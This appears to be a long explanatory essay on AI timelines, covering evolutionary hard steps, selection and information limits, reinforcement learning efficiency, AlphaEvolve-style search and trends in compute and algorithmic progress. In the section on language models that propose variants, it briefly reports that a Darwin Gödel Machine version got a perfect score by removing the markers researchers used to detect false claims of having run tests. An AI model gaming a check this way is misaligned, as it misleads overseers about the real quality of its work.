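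The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. It reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history so far. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need almost 88%. Complex cells need far less, at most 0.4%, but even that was probably unavailable for the first half of the Earth's history. On this account, people arrived late because the conditions they need are recent, and human evolution may have been fairly likely once those conditions existed.

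Biologists often treat a transition as improbable if it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for why a transition might seem unique. The first lineage to make the transition may fill the niche or alter the environment so much that no other lineage can repeat it. Early photosynthetic microbes, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Alternatively, other lineages may have made the transition and died out without leaving recognisable traces. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria between 90 and 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody today could tell that such structures had been acquired twice.

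Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two candidates, life and photosynthesis, because both began before the air contained oxygen. Researchers disagree about whether a lack of oxygen delayed animals, because they do not know how much there was or how much the earliest animals needed. The rise of oxygen could also have been improbable, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the older model. They suggest testing it against their own by looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on the older planets.

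For AI, the cause of the delay matters less than whether evolution needed luck once the environment was suitable, because programmers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up. The oxygen account makes our timing more informative about that luck. If human-like animals became possible only 400 million years ago and would remain possible for another 1.1 billion, we arrived 27% of the way through a window of 1.5 billion years. If evolution needed one hard step in that window, 27% of the planets that completed it in time would do so this early. With two hard steps the figure is 7%, and with three it is 2%. Shulman and Bostrom make the more general point that built-in delays tighten the limit on the number of hard steps. The oxygen account is therefore compatible with one hard step late in the development of brains, but it makes several unlikely.

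### How much to raise the evolution anchor

A simple correction is to divide the compute in the evolution anchor by the chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence. If the chance is one in 10²⁰, Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes 10⁶¹ FLOP, enough to rerun evolution on 10²⁰ separate planets and expect one success. A single, longer run would probably need much less compute, because the chance of completing N hard steps grows as the Nth power of the time available.

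Erdil worked out how much less in the discussion of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, using a model by Hanson in which civilisations that expand across space start out roughly a billion light years apart. A region that size contains about 10²⁰ planets, so each planet has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing such a civilisation in 10 billion years. To make success reasonably likely, the run would have to be about 10^(20/N) times as long.

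| Hard steps | Longer run needed | Evolution anchor after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10² times | 10⁴³ FLOP |
| 5 | 10⁴ times | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| 1 | 10²⁰ times | 10⁶¹ FLOP |

Hanson estimated about ten steps, so Erdil considered the correction relatively insignificant. Four or five steps, the number that best fits the Earth's timing, would raise the anchor by four or five orders of magnitude.

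These corrections depend on all the steps being about equally hard. If one of the ten steps accounted for nearly all the improbability, a run 100 times as long would be enough for the other nine but not for that one, and the correction would approach 20 orders of magnitude. The timing of evolution on Earth cannot rule this out, because the difficulty of each step cancels out of the calculation. The figure of 10²⁰ is also uncertain, because it comes from a model of civilisations that nobody has observed.

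However, the correction applies only if at least one of the hard steps came after the first neurons, where Cotra's count begins. Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells would explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations without making intelligence any harder to program. Erdil also noted that all the luck might lie in an early step whose equivalent AI researchers have already achieved. In that case, the anchor should stay at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

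One commenter proposed a 10% chance that the anchor should be ten times higher and a 10% chance that it should be ten times lower. These adjustments are too symmetrical, because the selection effect hides good luck and so tends to make evolution look easier than it was. A more reasonable adjustment would leave the central estimate where it is, or raise it by a few orders of magnitude, and allow a small chance that the requirement is far more computation than people could ever perform.

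The objection therefore weakens the anchor more as an upper bound than as a central estimate. If Cotra moved half of the anchor's 10% weight to requirements too large to meet this century, her probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall by at most five percentage points. Her neural network estimates would hardly change, because they depend on brain size and the measured behaviour of machines, not on how likely intelligence was to evolve.

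## What repeated selection achieves in evolution, training and search

Evolution, training and search all produce improvements by repeated selection, but the gain per round differs enormously among them. This section starts with breeders' arithmetic because they have measured such gains for more than a century.

### One round and many

The breeder's equation predicts the result of one round of selection:

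R = h² × S

The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average for a trait is above the population's. The response R is how far their offspring's average is above the population's. The heritability h² is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. If a flock's fleeces average 4 kg, the chosen rams and ewes average 5 kg, and heritability is 0.4, their lambs will average 4.4 kg.

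Stricter selection within a single generation has diminishing returns. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the top half of the population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top tenth 1.75 and the top hundredth 2.67. Repeating the selection over generations works better, because mating mixes the parents' genes into combinations that no individual in the previous generation had. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, and about a hundred generations later it had risen from under 5% to around 20%, far above that of any plant in the original field.

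Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, applied the same reasoning to human intelligence. They assumed that a genetic test could predict the IQs of a couple's embryos, and that these predictions would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 IQ points (1.54 × 7.5). *How to Make Superbabies* gives lower, more recent estimates.

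| Embryos in one round | Gain with a standard deviation of 7.5 points | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.5 points |

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a single round of selection would have modest effects on society, but that large effects could accumulate over several generations. *Iterated embryo selection* would avoid the wait for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into sperm and eggs, combine them into new embryos and select again. If every round added the full 11.5 points, five rounds of ten embryos would add 58 points. Selecting once from all fifty embryos would add only 17, and reaching 58 in one round would take roughly 10¹⁴ embryos.

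Real gains would be smaller, mainly because genetic tests predict intelligence poorly. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern put the upper limit for selecting the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points if common genetic variants explain a third of the variation in test scores. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, current tests explain only 4.9% of the variation within families and could explain at most about 14%. At 4.9%, Gwern's upper limit would fall to between 3 and 4 points.

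Repeated rounds also use up the variation they depend on, because embryos differ less as favoured variants become universal. A test based on ordinary people also becomes less reliable as the embryos' combinations of genes become more unusual. Nobody knows whether the variants' effects would keep adding up far outside the normal range. The main technical obstacle is that researchers cannot yet reliably make human sperm and eggs from stem cells.

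### Information gained per generation

Biologists also measure selection in bits, which makes selection easier to compare with computer training. A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit.

The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 how fast a population can gain information. In his model, an individual has G genes, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. It can gain on the order of √G bits per generation if it reproduces sexually, but at most about one bit if it doesn't.

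For example, if G is 10⁸ and the genes start out random, individuals have 50 million good genes on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 4,000. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round can gain nearly as much. Almost all the genes become good within roughly 20,000 generations, compared with 50 million if the average rose by only one good gene per generation. Without sex, good genes in different individuals cannot come together in one descendant.

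Worden (2022) rejects MacKay's result in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. His own limit, first derived in 1995, is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per couple. With four offspring, the limit is one bit, with or without sexual reproduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a similar limit of one bit per generation for mammals in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

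Worden objects that genes do not contribute separately to fitness. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. This part of the objection is weak, because MacKay's model only uses the ranking of individuals, and a product ranks them in the same order as the sum of its factors' logarithms. Worden's example of protein folding is stronger, since the effect of one change in a protein can depend on many others.

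In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit that depends on population size and on how much fitness varies. For a given amount of variation in fitness, weak selection can accumulate up to N times as much information as extremely strong selection, where N is now the population size. They explain that older limits, including Worden's, were stricter because they ignored chance. John Baez reaches a related result in *Information Geometry 16*, that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness.

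These limits don't guarantee that selection will find anything. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a model in which a population starts with a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change helps. If the sites in the genome act independently, selection finds the best possible genome, which requires changing about 75% of the sites. If every site affects every other, selection stops after about ln(3L − 1) changes, where L is the number of sites. For a genome of 5 million sites, that means about 3.75 million changes in the first case and about 17 in the second. Real genomes are somewhere in between, so the number of rounds alone is a poor measure of what evolution could achieve.

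Worden concludes that the last 2 million years could have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, to the design of the human brain, at less than one bit per generation and 25 years per generation. He infers that this is tiny compared with the information mammalian brains already contained. MacKay's limit would allow far more, and even if Worden is right, 10 kilobytes of design can be very hard to find.

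### Gradient descent and random trials

Neural networks are usually trained with gradient descent. This algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Evolution strategies find that direction by trial and error. The program makes n copies of the network, adds a different random change εᵢ to each, scores them, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

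new θ = θ + (α / nσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ stands for the parameters, F for the score, σ for the size of the random changes and α for the size of the step. The method needs only a score, so it works even when nobody can calculate how the score depends on each parameter.

In a large network, though, most random directions are nearly useless. With d parameters, n random directions capture on average about √(n/d) of the slope that gradient descent calculates exactly. For 10 billion parameters, a trial of one direction captures a hundred-thousandth of the slope, and capturing half takes 2.5 billion trials. By the usual rule of thumb, calculating the slope exactly takes only as much compute as three trials on the same data.

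Evolution strategies often do better than the number of parameters being trained would suggest. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used them to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari games the method needed only three to ten times as much data as a standard algorithm. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues improved language models with billions of parameters using only 30 random variants per round. Useful changes to a trained network are probably much easier to find at random than its parameter count suggests.

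Biological evolution is closer to these random trials, which is one more reason to expect training to need far less compute than evolution did. But gradient descent only adjusts a network's parameters, and researchers still choose the network's design and training task largely by trial and error.

### Learning from pass or fail

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers combines selection with gradient-based training. A model writes out a solution, and a program marks it right or wrong. The training algorithm then uses gradients to make the steps in successful attempts more likely, but the only new information it gets about each attempt is the mark.

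If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a mark is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information from each pass/fail attempt is highest, at one bit, when the success rate is 50%. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, because successes are informative but rare, and failures provide little information because they are expected. It is also 0.08 bits at 99%, so improving a skill the model already has is slow by this measure too.

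In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used this limit to argue that AI progress was entering a less efficient phase. Predicting text gives a model up to 16 bits of information per token early in training and about 3 bits later. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guessed that a model writes a million tokens per attempt. He concluded that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as text prediction for the same compute.

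A million attempts at hard problems provide at most a million bits in total, or 125 kilobytes, while ten trillion tokens of text at 3 bits each provide nearly 4 terabytes.

Ord suspected that reinforcement learning would bring narrower gains than predicting text. Predicting text taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills developers choose to train. If so, benchmark scores would overstate general progress. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster since October 2025, but this does not refute Ord's suspicion, because developers often train on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure.

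He also pointed out weaknesses in his argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from text than they allow. Much of what it learns is worthless, such as the exact wording of a careless online comment, while the result of a task is nearly always relevant. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit.

An experiment from the same autumn supports the low estimate of information but weakens the pessimistic conclusion. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning worked as well when they trained only a very small set of added parameters as when they trained the whole model. Very little information seems to be enough for large gains if the model already has most of the necessary skills, since it may only have to learn which ones to use.

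Ord also has evidence from measured performance. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published results to estimate that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning at run time. In *How well does RL scale* he combined this with estimates of how run-time compute compares with training, and concluded that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The reply is fair, since a trend fitted to a few models from one company cannot support such a precise ratio, but it does not address the limit on information per attempt.

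### Language models that propose variants

Search can also improve a program without changing the model that writes it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the result.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and gives them to a language model along with their scores.
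3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new version and scores it automatically.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about three quarters and improved on it for a fifth. Google also used it to schedule work in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models too, cutting training time by 1%.

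The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the same month, applies the method to a programming assistant that edits its own code. The underlying language model stays the same, but the assistant can change its tools and how it works. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system archives the versions that work as possible parents of later ones. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14% to 31% on another. Among other changes, the improved versions had better tools for editing files and compared several solutions before choosing one.

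Both systems keep some versions that are not currently the best. Hledík and colleagues note that this is also necessary in breeding and evolutionary algorithms, where very strong selection brings faster gains at first but smaller gains in the long run because it destroys diversity.

In AlphaEvolve, the proposals improve only because the prompt contains better examples. A newer system, TTT-Discover, also trains the model that makes the proposals, applying reinforcement learning to a single problem while trying to solve it. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described it in January 2026. Using an openly available model and a few hundred dollars per problem, they improved on the best known results for several problems in mathematics and for code that runs on graphics chips.

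These searches need far fewer trials than evolution because the variants are not random. The language model that proposes them was trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so its proposals often make sense before anyone tests them. It is hard to say how much of the searches' success comes from selection and how much from the people who wrote the training data.

The test determines what such a system can improve. A computer that scores one version per second can test a million in twelve days, but if each score requires a month-long experiment, only twelve successive rounds fit in a year. The test must also be hard to cheat. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop the assistant from falsely claiming to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. There is no quick automatic test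 for sound judgement or a good choice of research topic, so these methods are much better suited to programming and mathematics than to the whole range of work that definitions of AGI cover.

### Which biological process training resembles

The evolution and lifetime anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so it matters a great deal which one training resembles. Evolution shapes a learner over many generations, which researchers call the outer loop, and the learner then acquires its knowledge in one lifetime, the inner loop. Humans also have a third process, cultural accumulation, through which each generation passes on what it has learned to the next.

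Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2021 that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build AGI. He compares the genome to the code that defines a learning algorithm, and a lifetime of learning to training. On this view, researchers take evolution's place when they write the code, and they can design the algorithm by thinking instead of running a vast blind search. Byrnes doubts that today's language models contain the right algorithm, and he expects fairly modest compute to be enough once somebody finds it.

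In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope also compared training with lifetime learning, but drew a different conclusion. He was answering people who expected AI to make a sudden leap because humans had. In his account, our ancestors learned a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it was lost when they died, and evolution could pass on only slow changes in their genes. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people inherit what others had learned. Pope argues that AI developers can't repeat this gain, because training already keeps what a model learns and draws on human culture. He therefore sees no reason in human history to expect a similar leap.

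Byrnes answered in 2025 that absorbing existing knowledge differs from creating it. People built science and technology by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without a fixed end point. A system that learned to do this by itself could still advance suddenly. The disagreement is partly about whether current methods already do this. AlphaEvolve generates, selects and builds on ideas within a single problem that has an automatic test, but it does not decide which problems are worth solving.

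Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared the text-prediction phase of training to evolution in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He called it a "crappy evolution", a practical way of giving a model the built-in abilities that animals inherit. A zebra, for example, can run soon after birth, before it has had time to learn how. But he also stressed that language models are unlike animals because they come from imitating human documents. He complained that reinforcement learning rewards every step in a successful attempt, including the mistakes, and called the process "sucking supervision through a straw". He also thought that models have no culture of their own, since they do not yet write books for one another and build on them.

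*The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes the best-known case for the importance of culture. It cites tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. It also describes European explorers who starved in Australia in 1861 in places where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern, nardoo, without the preparation that makes it safe. They lacked knowledge that the local people had built up over many generations, though their brains were no worse.

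Learning to predict text resembles cultural learning because the model learns from what people chose to write down. Unlike a child, however, the model begins with almost no useful expectations and reads vastly more. The algorithm that adjusts its parameters is closer to lifetime learning than to evolution, since it changes one learner in response to experience. A single analogy for the whole process is therefore misleading, and anyone who argues from one should specify which feature of it they are relying on.

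### What the dates in human history can show

People often use the timing of human evolution to argue that the last stretch to human-level AI will be short. The dates are approximate.

| Starting point | Years ago | Share of the time since the first neurons | Human generations of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 600 million | 100% | Not applicable |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 1% | 240,000 |
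| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.05% | 12,000 |
| Writing | 5,000 | 0.0008% | 200 |

The 600 million years since the first neurons are a poor guide to how long engineers will take to build AGI, because much of the selection in that time had nothing to do with intelligence.

The split from chimpanzees is more informative about the last stage. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the 240,000 generations since then were probably too few for a complete redesign, especially under Worden's limit. This suggests that a system with most of an ape's abilities may need only limited changes to reach human level. But current AI systems did not develop in that order. They can write essays and prove theorems but are still worse than apes at many physical tasks, so nobody can say how far along the path from ape to human they are.

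For most of the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, people with brains much like ours lived without farming or cities, so a brain capable of modern science is not enough to produce it. A capable machine would not need as long, because it could start from the knowledge people have already recorded. The human delay is mainly evidence that a civilisation's abilities can differ greatly from those of its individual members.

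Writing has existed for about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, which is too short a time for genetic change to explain much of the growth in human abilities since then. Most of that growth must have come from accumulated knowledge, larger populations and better tools. Machines that can copy and share what they learn might accumulate knowledge faster. We cannot infer how fast from human history, because people also had to produce food, train each generation from birth and wait for the results of experiments.

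### What each comparison implies for timelines

If developers must reproduce evolution's search, AGI could be many decades away, even if the search takes far less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP that animal brains performed during evolution. Developers are unlikely to need such a search for anything that existing networks can learn, because they can use gradient descent and informed proposals. The evolutionary estimate remains relevant if AGI requires a new learning algorithm that people can find only through something close to blind search.

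If training corresponds to a lifetime and Byrnes is right about the missing algorithm, when AGI arrives depends mainly on when somebody discovers that algorithm. AGI could arrive soon after a breakthrough or remain decades away, and steady progress in language models would give little warning. If Pope is right that current training already captures the important part of lifetime learning, continued improvement is more likely than a sudden leap, and extrapolating from existing systems is more reliable.

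The cultural comparison suggests that models can approach human ability quickly in any subject that people have written about extensively. Going further requires new knowledge, and so some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Progress should then be fastest where a computer can check the answer, and slower where people must judge the work or wait for an experiment. The cultural comparison fits the results of systems such as AlphaEvolve better than the other two do. It also suggests that an automated programmer will arrive before AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unless automated programmers and researchers find more efficient ways to learn or test the remaining skills.

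## How fast effective compute grows

The compute argument also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra underestimated this rate in 2020, which is one reason her dates now look late. Effective compute grows because developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more computation, training runs last longer, and better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP.

Multiplying all four rates would count the length of runs twice, because a longer run also costs more. There are two ways to split the physical part of the growth without this mistake:

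training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The trend tracks the five largest models at any given time, whose training compute has risen roughly 10,000-fold. Researchers can calculate a model's training compute when its developer publishes the model's size and training data. Otherwise they have to estimate how many chips the developer used and for how long.

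The estimate is less certain for recent models because the leading companies have stopped publishing these details. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 did 28 months earlier, which is growth of about four times a year. As of October 2026, no public estimate appears to exist for any closed frontier model released this year. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The fivefold rate therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 well, but applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

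The cost of training has grown about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and chip performance per dollar about 1.49 times. Together they give

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2,

close to the measured growth in compute. The close match is partly luck, since the price trend only goes back to 2023. If we take the ends of the confidence intervals for compute and price, spending could have grown anywhere from 2.4 to 4.4 times a year. OpenAI's total spending on compute, which covers much more than training, is on a similar path: the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

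### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimated performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so that lower precision alone would not make a chip appear better. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

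This growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year average that includes one such switch is an unreliable basis for predicting the next three years. But growth over a longer period was similar: Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also comes to roughly 49% a year if we count nine years between them.

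The measure uses the speeds on chips' specification sheets, which real programs do not reach. It also uses purchase prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply. When chips are that scarce, developers who rent may get less computation for their money even as chips improve.

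### How long a run can last

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate comes from a trend line through 38 models whose training time is known or can be estimated. If compute grows fivefold a year and training time 1.4-fold, the combined speed of the chips in a run must grow about 3.6-fold a year.

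Training time cannot keep growing at this rate, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and algorithms that are soon out of date. Someone who starts later can overtake it. Suppose that hardware improves by a factor h each year and algorithms by a factor a. A run that lasts T years starts with chips and methods that are (h × a)^T times worse than those available when it ends. Its result is then proportional to

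T / (h × a)^T,

which is highest when T = 1 / ln(h × a). With Epoch AI's values of 1.35 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI expects training times to reach this limit around May 2027, though its interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute would then grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of five, unless developers added chips faster. The limit depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold each year, the limit falls to less than five months, and some developers may already have reached it.

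### Compute outside the largest run

Forecasters who track only the largest training run now miss most of the compute used to develop AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These estimates are based on OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts.

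If each of the 1.7 million sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a year, OpenAI could perform

1.7 × 10⁶ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) = 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

about 40 times Grok 4's training run. In 2025 the company used roughly half its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. Even within that second half, final training runs are probably a small part. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments.

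Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate the compute used for a training run from a developer's other compute, because the model has to generate millions of attempts before it can learn from them. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, and the usual compute estimate for a small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Forecasters still need to know how large a single run can be, because the anchors from biology and scaling laws concern single runs. But total computing capacity better indicates how much searching, testing and data generation supports a run. OpenAI's total capacity has grown about fourfold each year, so for now the two measures give similar growth rates.

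The estimates for other companies are less certain. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Google DeepMind at 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million, and Anthropic at 1.2 million, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.7 million. Google owns far more chips than this but also uses them for its cloud customers and other products.

### Inferring the gain from algorithms

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, because developers usually change the algorithm, the data and the amount of compute at the same time. Instead, researchers estimate how much compute a new model would have needed with older methods. Some track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. Others fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date.

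In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well models predict text in two standard collections. The formula extends a scaling law so that models trained later can make smaller errors with the same size and amount of data. The researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to three.

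The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given time. But the companies with the most compute often have the best researchers too, so the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on tests of skill instead. A single test is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute F:

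C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing small and large models in the same family, where the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average slope of 0.168, the yearly saving in compute is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times.

This result depends heavily on k, which they could estimate for only three families of Meta's Llama models.

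| Family | Slope k | Yearly gain from algorithms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

If compute does less to raise capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement, so a low slope gives a high rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the rate would be close to the 2024 estimate.

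### Catching up with the best models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives the highest estimates. For each of several performance levels, the post fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median of these lines gives a gain of 16 times a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The post's overall guess for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

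This approach needs few assumptions about how compute affects performance, but each line rests on only a handful of models. One of MIRI's lines implies a 30,000-fold gain per year. In an even stranger example from Anson Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

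Catching up to the best models is also easier than improving on them. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, and took only 3% of the compute to train. Distillation affects how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it, which matters for how widely the capability spreads. It does not let the leading company build a model better than its best one with the same compute, so MIRI's rates are too high for forecasting when AI will first reach a new level.

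Better data probably explains much of the gain at the frontier too. Developers now filter their training text carefully, pay experts to write examples and use models to generate more. Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress". His best guess is a gain of ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes gains from the training that follows text prediction, which most estimates cover poorly. He also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that took about the same compute to train but did much better on a test of general knowledge. That comparison suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

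Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around a gain of three or four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three with halving times of 6 to 8 months. The first is the 2024 result, and the second is a guess of about four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which measured how quickly the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls. After removing the effect of falling hardware prices, it found a gain of about three times a year. Because this estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, the agreement is weaker support for any single number than it looks.

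### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates treat an algorithmic improvement as saving the same share of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most individually saved less than half the compute. Because their effects overlapped, together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate effects would give.

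The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was the exception. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. They estimated that, at that size, the switch to transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains made training about 3,400 times as efficient, or 2.1 times a year, compared with the 22,000 times that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. For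 a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period was about 20 times.

On this account, most of the measured progress came from two ideas whose value rose as developers spent more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this can be mistaken for a steady flow of inventions. If researchers keep comparing new models with an old design, the gap widens every year as training runs get larger, even if nobody has invented anything since. For example, Gundlach and colleagues considered a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as compute increases, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

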